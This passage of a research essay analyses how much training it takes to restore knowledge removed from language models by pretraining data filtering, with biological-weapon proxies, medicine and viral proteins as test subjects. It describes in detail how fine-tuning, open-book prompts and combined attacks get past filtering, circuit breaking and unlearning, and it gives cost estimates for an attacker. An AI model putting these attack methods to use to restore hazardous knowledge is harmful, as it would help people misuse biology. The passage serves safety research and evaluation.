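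One result supports this argument. Facts about a persona, such as a park ranger's knowledge of Yosemite, were not significantly easier to learn than facts about comb jellies or referees. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers always taught personas through role-play conversations.

The argument shows that there is no sharp line between tone and fact, but the missing-information claim doesn't depend on one. Each step towards the World Cup adds details, and the bit count measures how much information they add. A persona with thousands of biographical details would be as hard to teach as any other large body of facts, even if a developer classed it as style.

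A more serious problem is that the study never measured how little training a tone needs. Each tone dataset had 200,000 characters, as many as a dataset for 20 facts. If those facts averaged 10 bits each, the tone had 40 times as much text per missing bit. A much smaller dataset would probably have been enough to teach the tone, but the high score doesn't show how small. A fair test would be to shrink both datasets until accuracy fell below a chosen level.

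### How facts build up and fade

A model also has to keep a fact while it trains on other text. An early study of this, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

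Each time a passage appeared, the model's probability for the right words rose sharply, then fell as training continued. The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended up at a similar level.

If a model sees a fact again before the gain from the last exposure has faded, the gains add up until the model can state the fact. Chang and colleagues argue that if the interval between exposures is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long training continues. They call the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". Cutting the batch size by a factor of 16 made the threshold dozens of times shorter, measured in tokens. Fine-tuning on a small dataset has an advantage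 because each pass repeats every fact after a short interval.

Some of the training needed to learn facts from scratch goes into learning how to look them up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies much like Allen-Zhu and Li's. The model quickly learned which details were common overall, then made no visible progress for a while before it began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost directly proportional to the number of people.

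During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that connect a name to the detail it has to predict. When the researchers gave a new model these patterns from the start, the plateau disappeared. A pretrained model already has ways of recalling facts, so it should need fewer exposures than a model trained from scratch.

But what a model has already learned can also make new facts harder to learn. Zucchet and colleagues' model made confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. Correcting a prediction like that takes more bits than starting with no information. A model that treats 200 birth cities as equally likely needs 7.6 bits to identify the right one, but a model that is confident of the wrong city might give the right one a probability of 1/2,000 and need 11 bits.

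Fine-tuning on new people also destroyed much of the model's knowledge of the old ones. Most of the damage came in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies repaired only part of this damage.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues studied the same problem in more recent models in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026). They taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B one after another, for example that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. They trained the model on each fact for 24 steps, using either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

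After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. Extra repetition didn't make up for the lack of variety, since 192 steps on repeated statements left the model no more consistent at applying a fact it had just learned.

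The researchers then separately varied how they taught an original fact and the ten facts that followed it. How they taught the original fact made little difference. The model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact when they taught the later facts through varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements.

So whether a model can still use a fact can depend largely on the training that follows it. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. Even with varied examples, the model's score on a small set of general questions fell from 81% to 62% after 20 facts. *MixSD* reports that such damage can be avoided by training on text closer to what the model would have written itself. This preserved up to 100% of the model's other abilities,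 while standard fine-tuning preserved as little as 1%.

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still have kept much of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Most of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later. In the median case, the original statement had kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given it. Measured by code length, the model had lost less than a third of what it had gained, so relearning the fact should be easier than learning it was. The researchers didn't test this, and their measure depends on a single sentence per fact.

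### The same 1,000 facts at two prices

Suppose someone invents 1,000 lighthouses, each with a staircase of 1 to 1,024 steps. If a model has no information about the step counts, storing each one takes 10 bits, and storing all of them takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes.

One teacher writes articles about the lighthouses' keepers, paintwork and stairs. Another writes varied questions and answers, such as how many steps a lighthouse has, or how many a keeper climbs in two trips to the top. Each writes 10 million characters, or about 2.5 million tokens, and trains an identical model on them for ten passes. The scores below are made up, but *From Style to Facts* reports a gap in the same direction.

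| | Articles | Varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Tokens processed in training | 25 million | 25 million |
| Lighthouses answered correctly | 200 | 800 |
| Bits learned | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per bit learned | 12,500 | 3,125 |

Counting each answer as either 10 bits or none is crude, because a model can partly know a number. But the first teacher could turn the articles into questions without learning anything new about the lighthouses, and the model might then need only a quarter as many tokens to learn each bit. A developer who tests a filtered model by fine-tuning it only on articles may therefore overestimate how hard it is to restore the knowledge.

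A better model of relearning cost has two factors:

$$\text{cost} \approx B \times c$$

Here $B$ is the number of missing bits and $c$ is the price per bit, in tokens, training steps or money. The experiments suggest that $c$ depends on:

- the format of the training text and how much its wording varies;
- how much unrelated text surrounds the facts, and how long the model goes between exposures;
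- how many facts it has to learn, and how much room its weights or adapter have left;
- what it already has, since working recall lowers the price and confident mistakes raise it;
- the size of the model, the batch size and other training settings;
- whether the model must recite the facts, answer questions about them or reason with them, and how much of its other ability it has to keep.

The formula could explain any result if researchers were free to choose $c$, the training needed per missing bit, afterwards. It makes a prediction only if they measure $c$ separately or hold it constant. Still, the variation found so far is limited. Junk text cut the knowledge stored from the same exposures by a factor of 20, and repeated statements cut correct answers about earlier facts by a factor of 46. The field of 20,000 facts has 20,000 times as many missing bits as the pirate voice, so the voice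 should still take much less training even if its $c$ is many times higher. But if one body of facts has only three times as many missing bits as another, a difference in $c$ could easily mean that the larger one takes less training.

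## Biology knowledge filtered out of the training data

Researchers can calculate how many bits a model lacks when the missing facts are invented. They can't do this for a real science, where facts overlap and a model can infer some of them from others. They can still remove the science from the training data and see how hard it is to teach the model afterward. O'Brien and colleagues did this with one area of biology, which served as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

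### Deleting the documents

The filter begins with a word list. The WMDP collection includes 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy subjects. The researchers used a large Llama model to search 15,231 of them for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then kept the 6,178 terms most specific to these subjects. The filter treats any document containing two or more of the terms as suspect.

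The word list is fast but imprecise. In a check against labelled documents, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% to 58% of everything it flagged was about the proxy subjects. A student's notes on vaccines, for example, could easily contain two of the terms. The second stage therefore uses a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to determine which of the flagged documents to delete. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the training computation.

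O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter deleted every suspect document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus and 9.4% of those in a smaller final corpus, which was rich in scientific papers and worked questions. The weak filter did the same on the main corpus but used the classifier on the final one, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

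The filter removed 8.4% of the main corpus, about 35 million documents, or more than a thousand for every proxy paper in WMDP. Many were probably harmless biology and medicine. Deleting the harmless text doesn't seem to have made the filter much more effective, although it could have, because a model can sometimes work out a fact from related text. When the researchers also used the classifier on the main corpus, letting some suspect documents back in, the model's scores on the proxy subjects hardly changed.

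Every 6.9-billion-weight model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and a little of the filtered models' text was used twice to make up the total. Filtering did no obvious damage to general ability. On average across four general tests, the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%.

### What the tests measure

WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Many of the answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, leaving 868 "robust" questions.

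They also used a test that never shows the model the options together. It puts each option after the question separately, measures the probability that the model gives to the option's words, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. That option takes the fewest bits per token to encode, so this test comes closest in the paper to measuring missing information. They dropped questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those where one option is "all of the above", which left 1,076 questions.

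| Model | All questions | Questions with shortcuts | Robust questions | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

When each answer option is scored separately, the filtered models do no better than guessing. On the robust questions, they still score 9 or 10 points above chance. This may be because general biology knowledge is enough to rule out an implausible option, or because some shortcuts remained after the clean-up.

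The unfiltered model had learned little of this material either. A model that can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$, so the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the robust questions and 15% of those with separately scored options without guessing. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is 74 robust questions and 128 of the others. The researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, to save the rest of their compute for filtering. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the robust questions. A model with that score has more of this knowledge to lose, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it a filter would remove.

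The filter also had an unusual advantage because its word list came from the same collection of papers that the question writers had used. The researchers therefore knew almost exactly which knowledge the test would cover, while a developer worried about real misuse would have to guess which knowledge to filter out.

### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers to restore the knowledge. They did this four times per model, twice adjusting every weight and twice training a low-rank adapter. Each run went through the papers twice, covering about 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

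The filtered models resisted for the whole run of 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining, according to the paper. They may still have learned something in that time. Because the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, the result is a minimum for how long the models can resist this one kind of attack, and the researchers think other attacks would probably work better.

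Measuring the attack in steps also makes it look more extreme than it was. Among the earlier attacks the paper lists on models with at least a billion weights, the longest ran for 3,000 steps but used only one text sequence per step. Another ran for 1,000 steps with up to 64 sequences per step, or about 64,000 in total. The attack on the filtered models ran for 10,000 steps with 16 sequences per step, or 160,000 in total, so it used ten times as many steps as the 1,000-step attack but only two and a half times as many sequences.

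The strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main corpus, assuming the deleted documents were of average length. The papers used in the attack contain about 150 million distinct tokens, less than half a percent of that.

In a later version of the paper, from 2026, O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker uses the deleted text instead. They took the 80,000 documents from the final corpus that their classifier had rated most likely to contain proxy knowledge. Training on 150 million tokens of these documents restored less than training on as many tokens of the WMDP papers, especially when the test scored options separately. The papers evidently contained more of the relevant facts. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

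### Training that supplies no biology

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings but replaced the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on other subjects. This control bears most directly on the missing-information claim, and its text contains almost none of the missing information.

They applied it to the filtered models and to models protected by circuit breaking, which alters the finished model rather than its training data. Circuit breaking trains small adapters at several layers. On ordinary text, the adapters leave the model's internal activity unchanged. On text about the unwanted subject, they push the activity in a direction unrelated to the original, so the later layers can't use it.

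Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering looked about equally good. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple choice, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the options were scored separately. When the models were then trained on WikiText, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and those models' scores on the proxy subjects rose again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

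WikiText can't have taught the first group of models the answers. Even if a few of the Wikipedia articles touched on biology, the filtered models trained on the same articles and gained nothing. As when maths problems undid refusal training, the knowledge was already in the first group's weights, and circuit breaking had only blocked it. Those models were therefore missing very few bits of information.

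The control is weaker evidence about how much biology the filtered models lacked. It shows that this training didn't bring out any hidden biology, as you would expect if there was none. But the result would have been the same whether a model was missing a hundred facts or a hundred thousand.

Two further experiments gave the models little or no relevant biology. The researchers worried that the filter had deleted so many exam-like documents that the filtered models were bad at multiple choice, so in one experiment they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the listed biology removed. Familiarity with the format raised both models' scores on the robust questions by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 points.

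In the other experiment, whose result is harder to explain, the researchers disturbed the model's internal activity while it read the prompt, without changing its weights. They tuned the disturbance until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. Picking the right option in 32 four-way questions takes only 64 bits, so the practice answers can't have contained the answers to hundreds of other questions. The gain disappeared when the options were scored separately, and the researchers suspect that the disturbance had brought out a general skill at multiple choice. If they are right, the same skill may account for some of the apparent recovery of knowledge in other multiple-choice studies.

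### How much information 305 million tokens contain

Any model that reads English would easily predict most of the 305 million tokens, so the token count overstates how much knowledge is missing.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the papers cost a filtered model an average of 0.05 bits per token more than they would cost a model that already had their content. Nobody has measured this number. Then 305 million tokens would carry

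$$305{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \approx 15{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

or about 1.9 megabytes, which is less than many single photographs. Even that is too high, because the second pass goes over the same papers, so the distinct text would carry only about half as much. Part of what remains is style, since a model that has read fewer virology papers is also worse at predicting how virologists write.

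Answering the test questions takes much less information than the papers contain. Choosing one option out of four takes 2 bits, so a complete answer key for the 868 robust questions would fit into 1,736 bits, or 217 bytes. Actual knowledge would take more than an answer key, but even if every question depended on a separate fact worth 100 bits, which is a generous estimate, the total would be about 87,000 bits, or around 1% of the information in the papers under the same illustrative assumption.

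The attack data probably held far more information than the test could use, yet the models still resisted. This makes it hard to treat 10,000 steps as a measure of missing bits, since much of the long resistance may come from how much training the models needed to learn each bit.

There are reasons to expect relearning to take a lot of training. The papers are long and the test asks direct questions, a combination that worked badly in *From Style to Facts*. The attack also trained on each paper only twice, compared with a hundred or more exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so the model saw a detail that appears in one sentence only two times.

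I think the WikiText result is good evidence that filtering leaves a model with something missing, while circuit breaking mostly doesn't, but that the length of the resistance is a poor measure of how much is missing.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering appears to work for biology but not for toxicity, where it barely slowed the return of harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because the two involve different kinds of content. They write that knowledge is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents". A propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost anything.

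The conjecture combines two conditions, precision and rarity, that don't always occur together. Precision determines how many bits a model lacks once the text is gone, and rarity determines whether a filter can remove the text. The freezing point of water is precise, but it appears in too many documents for any practical filter to remove. Prose in which every sentence ends with the name of a colour is very rare, but a short description can specify it. The bit count suggests that a model would retain the freezing point despite filtering, and that it could easily regain the colour style as long as it can assemble the style from parts it has.

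The researchers say they are speculating, and the 2026 version is no more confident. They tested knowledge in one domain on their own models. Their evidence on propensities comes from smaller models that other people built, with different filters and tests. Nobody has yet filtered both kinds of content out of one corpus and measured how quickly the same model relearns each.

Apart from any difference in precision, biology differs from abuse in having its own vocabulary. Searching for documents that contain any two words from a list of 6,178 catches 98% of the proxy documents, while an insult can consist entirely of everyday words. The filter may therefore have worked because biology is easy to find. To test this, researchers could try to filter out precise facts that people state in plain language, such as the oven settings for lantern bread. If the filter missed many of them, precision alone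 wouldn't make filtering durable.

### Adding false information

A confident mistake takes more bits to correct than ignorance does, so false information might make a filtered model even harder to teach. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One set of rewrites contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training for strongly filtered models.

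The false papers didn't work. They may have slightly slowed the models' relearning of the subject under fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice test. On other tests, they tended to raise the models' scores, which the researchers hadn't expected. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at spotting plausible options, even though its facts were wrong.

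They also blame the way they produced the errors. This could matter because Claude rewrote each paper separately, so nothing made the errors agree. Suppose three false recipes for lantern bread give kneading times of 3, 7 and 12 minutes. Training on all of them doesn't favor any one wrong value, so the right value still takes about 4 bits to encode. It would take more only if the recipes all gave the same wrong value. The false papers also restore the vocabulary and sentence patterns that the filter removed, which makes the true papers easier to predict.

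### Facts supplied in the prompt

Besides fine-tuning a model on missing facts, someone can paste them into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine that adds them automatically.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP papers. Models answered them "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well open-book, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. A few hundred tokens of the right text supplied knowledge that the models had struggled to learn from 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. However, each abstract helps with only one question, and someone has to find it first.

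Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at the open-book questions. It also protected them against prompts containing 16 worked examples, against which filtering alone had worked less well. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then gave them the abstracts.

A result by Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, helps explain why the two safeguards work against different things. Their paper isn't about harmful knowledge. It measures what a model gains from a piece of text in bits saved on later questions, whether the text is in the prompt or the model has trained on it. On average, the saving is

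$$\text{bits saved} = I(Q;Z) + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

Here $Q$ is the answer to the question and $Z$ is what the model retains from the text, so $I(Q;Z)$ is the information it retains about the answer. Prior repair is what the model gains from learning what answers generally look like. Decoding loss is information the model retains but fails to use.

Suppose a question about the oven dial position for lantern bread has 16 equally likely answers. A prompt containing the recipe supplies 4 bits, and a model that reads it properly saves all 4. A recipe for an unrelated loaf contains no information about lantern bread, so it can only correct the model's prior. If the model had been putting half its probability on answers that aren't dial positions, the unrelated recipe could save at most 1 bit.

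Filtering leaves the model with no biology in its weights, but an abstract in the prompt restores the first term. Circuit breaking acts on the last term by scrambling the model's internal activity, so the model cannot use the answer even when it is in the abstract. Fine-tuning can undo the scrambling, which would explain why the combined attack succeeded.

The open-book result may even be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

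### Whether the attacker already has the facts

Both methods of restoring the knowledge require someone to supply it, and a person with the right papers could just read them. O'Brien and colleagues accept a version of this objection for search tools, because the model adds little if its user can look up the same information.

The usual reply is that having a document isn't the same as understanding it. A model might explain a difficult passage, combine results from several papers or identify where one contradicts another. For someone without a scientific education, this help could matter more than the facts. Filtering out one subject leaves most of these abilities intact because they come from general training.

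The open-book test doesn't settle which side is right. According to the paper, a non-expert who has the abstract should find the questions trivial, in which case the reader hardly needs a model. Yet the researchers asked Claude for questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. Each question also draws on a single abstract, so the test doesn't measure the ability to combine sources. A better test would give the same documents to people with and without a filtered model and compare how far each group got on a harmless task.

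Even if this objection is right, filtering still makes an attacker's task harder. The attacker has to know which facts are missing from the model and where to find them, whereas someone attacking an unfiltered model only needs a way past its safeguards.

That search may cost more than the training. WMDP reportedly cost over $200,000, but that figure covers cybersecurity as well as biology, and it includes writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The researchers guess that a fine-tuning dataset would cost "potentially tens of thousands of dollars", plus a lot of expert time. One of their attacks used 34 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $100, so a $20,000 dataset would cost about 200 times as much as the training run.

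The biology papers in WMDP had already been published, so most of the money must have gone to the experts who selected them and wrote the questions. The researchers note that dangerous information could be harder to collect than a harmless proxy.

When a model's weights are open, only one person has to restore the missing knowledge. That person can publish the new weights, and everyone who downloads them gets the facts without having to find the papers.

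## Medical text and viral proteins withheld from models of different sizes

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models of a single size, with 6.9 billion weights. Many released models are much larger, and size could either raise or lower the bit count. A larger model can work out more from the remaining text, so it may be missing less. But an unfiltered model of the same size also learns more from the withheld text, so the filtered model has more to learn to match it.

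### Removing medicine one token at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a proxy for harmful knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation.

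A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, but medical text is scattered across the web. A page about farming, for instance, might have a sentence on food poisoning. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. On the pages that a document classifier flagged as medical, only about half the tokens were medical.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a small classifier to label individual tokens, and tried two ways of withholding the medical ones. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never reads the original token.

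The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Some of their answers to open questions about health fell into repetition, and others were fluent but wrong, such as one that called dry lips a symptom of cancer and heart disease.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The most striking number in the paper is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with token removal. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

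$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. Cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 therefore makes the model about 84 times smaller, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million. Document filtering gave an about 30-fold slowdown, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with roughly 330 million weights.

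The smallest model in the series has 61 million weights and was trained with about 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The 7,000 figure therefore probably comes from extending the unfiltered models' trend line past the smallest model, so I would treat it as a rough estimate.

A large slowdown can also come from a modest difference in loss. If loss falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, a model slowed by a factor of 7,000 would have a loss only about 50% higher than its unfiltered counterpart's.

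The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

The slowdown measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from text with the medical content removed. An attacker would train the model on medical text, so these results don't measure the cost of an attack.

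### Relearning from medical papers

In a separate test of relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered model of the same size did. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that level in the fewest steps.

The paper compares the filtered models with one treated by RMU, a leading unlearning method that alters a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. The paper's claim of tenfold greater resistance therefore applies to token removal, not to filtering in general.

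Token removal was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering by the slowdown measure, but about nine times as effective in the relearning test. The RMU model began with three times the medical loss of the token-removal model and still caught up first. A model's loss on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much training it needs to relearn that subject.

Larger models needed less relearning as a proportion of their pretraining compute, but they had received far more pretraining, so a smaller proportion could still be a larger amount. Glarou and Jaggi ran a very similar test and counted the tokens. The last two columns below are calculated from their results for document filtering, at 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

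| Model size (weights) | Tokens to catch up, document filtering | Tokens to catch up, token filtering | Tokens per million of pretraining | Compute, smallest model = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 58 | 1 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 12 | 4.3 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 5 | 7 |

After document filtering, the largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest but seven times as much compute, because a larger model uses more compute per token. Model size may not have caused the last rise under token filtering, since Glarou and Jaggi also removed more text from their largest model's training data.

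These totals are suspiciously small. An unfiltered model with 1.03 billion weights would have trained on around 4 billion tokens of the withheld text. The filtered model matched it after training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, which can contain only a tiny fraction of the missing medical information.

The endpoint probably explains this. Both models had been trained on educational web pages, so neither had much practice at predicting research papers. The filtered model learned how medical papers are written during fine-tuning, but the unfiltered model it had to match was not fine-tuned. Zhang and Wu's experiment with PubMed abstracts showed that topic and style account for most of the early improvement in loss, so a filtered model can reach the target while still missing many facts. Rathi and Radford's test has the same weakness because it uses the same endpoint.

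### What a protein language model learns

A study of proteins avoids some of this difficulty because its models relearned from the same kind of data that the filter had removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from models based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models.

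A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so researchers can write it as a string of letters. ESM-2 trains on millions of these strings, learning to predict hidden letters from the rest. Guessing with equal probability among 20 letters gives a loss of $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits per letter. An unfiltered model with 650 million weights had a loss of about 2.8 bits per hidden letter for non-viral proteins and 3.2 for viral ones.

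The model saves those bits by learning patterns that evolution left in protein sequences. Proteins with a common ancestor differ in many places but tend to keep the amino acids they need to fold and work. If 15 of 16 relatives have the same amino acid at some position, a model that has learned the family's pattern can predict it in a new member with a loss of about 0.1 bits. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein also tend to change together. A model that has learned these patterns can estimate which mutations will do damage and which parts of a protein are in contact, without being trained on either task.

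Withholding a protein from the training data doesn't necessarily remove all information about it, because a model may be able to predict much of the protein from related ones that remain.

### Larger models had more to regain

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the sequences. A wider filter removed all viral proteins, which made up 0.88%. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones, for a total of 4.8%.

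They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins. The next table gives the extra bits each filtered model needed per hidden amino acid in viral proteins, and how much training it took to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The recovery figures are for the widest filter and the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The token counts are calculated from the reported compute and training schedule. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

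| Model size (weights) | Extra bits, viral proteins removed | Extra bits, relatives removed too | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | Under 0.04 | Up to 130 million |
| 35 million | 0.03 | 0.03 | Under 0.04 | Up to 130 million |
| 150 million | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29–0.44 | 260–390 million |
| 650 million | 0.18 | 0.23 | 4.1–4.6 | 920–1,050 million |
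| 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 14–24 | 790–1,310 million |

The recovery figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Even the most expensive recovery would cost less than 80 US dollars in rented computing time, not counting the work of finding suitable data. The researchers note that most of the relevant protein data is already public.

Filtering had almost no effect on the smallest models because they were too weak to learn much about viral proteins even from unfiltered data. As models grew, the unfiltered ones improved on viral proteins faster than the filtered ones did. Removing all viral proteins made no measurable difference to predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins at 8 or 35 million weights, but at 3 billion it lowered their average correlation with laboratory results by 0.12. Predictions for non-viral proteins barely changed at any size.

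The number of tokens needed for recovery clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million weights. Between 650 million and 3 billion the ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show whether the rise continued. The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did improve more in the same number of steps, but they also had a wider gap to close, which outweighed their faster improvement.

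Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They gave these models much less training than the original ESM-2 models received, and the gap was still widening when training stopped. With more pretraining, the larger models would probably have had even more to regain.

### The largest gap closed early

Within a single model, the size of the gap was a poor predictor of how much training would close it. In the model with 650 million weights, trained without any viral proteins, one of the five groups of viral test proteins accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss. Another group, containing proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses, accounted for 6.5%.

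The increase in loss did not measure missing information, since the group with the 82% increase was not the slowest to restore. The models trained with the widest filter had caught up on that group by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, while the group with the small gap took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs.

This is probably the same effect that made academic prose look important in Zhang and Wu's abstracts. A single viral family supplies nearly two-thirds of the proteins in the group with the large gap. Once a model has learned what that family's proteins have in common, it saves bits on each of them. The other group is probably more varied, so the model has to learn many patterns that each save only a few bits.

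### What relatives reveal

According to the missing-information claim, withheld content will be hard to restore only if the model can't get it from another source. The protein filters test this condition because the researchers trained models both with and without the non-viral relatives.

In the model with 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins and their relatives raised prediction loss by 0.37 bits per viral amino acid. Leaving the relatives in reduced the increase to 0.25 bits, so they made up for about a third of it. They made up for 22% at 650 million weights and 14% at 150 million. In the two smallest models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the same deletion leaves different proportions missing in different models, a developer can't find the proportion for a large model by testing a small one.

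Even the largest models were limited in what they could infer about withheld data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of models with 650 million weights, predictions got worse mainly for those families. Training on proteins from the remaining viral families did little to help the models predict the missing ones.

Training on related data after pretraining also closed little of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models when both received it. The researchers trained the filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the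 filtered model's gain must therefore have come from getting better at predicting mutation effects in general, not from recovering what the filter had removed.

Withheld text varies just as widely in how much of it a model can learn from the remaining text. Roland and colleagues trained small models on synthetic children's stories, leaving out some topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an unfiltered model would after 65% of the training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Stories about deadlines have the same kinds of sentences, children and happy endings as the others, so the model had already learned most of what it needed from those. The medical models were much larger, so the results can't be compared directly, but much medical content doesn't appear in text about other subjects.

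Some withheld material also stays in the data by accident. Rathi and Radford mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A model can learn a lot about a language from a few phrases, because the same grammar applies to sentences it has never seen. Stray medical phrases may likewise explain much of the difference between document filtering and token removal.

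An isolated fact can't be inferred from related examples or general rules. If one of the invented lighthouses had 613 steps, a model of any size could read about all the others and still not be able to work out that number. A larger model should therefore be missing a smaller proportion of a subject governed by regularities, such as a protein family, but just as much of a list of arbitrary numbers. Neither the medical nor the protein experiments measured arbitrary facts separately, so they can't show whether model size changes the number of exposures needed to learn each fact.

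### Whether larger models need less training

Larger models needed more compute to catch up in both subjects. They needed about as many tokens as smaller models for medicine after document filtering, and more for viral proteins, at least up to 650 million weights. On this evidence, larger models don't reliably need fewer examples.

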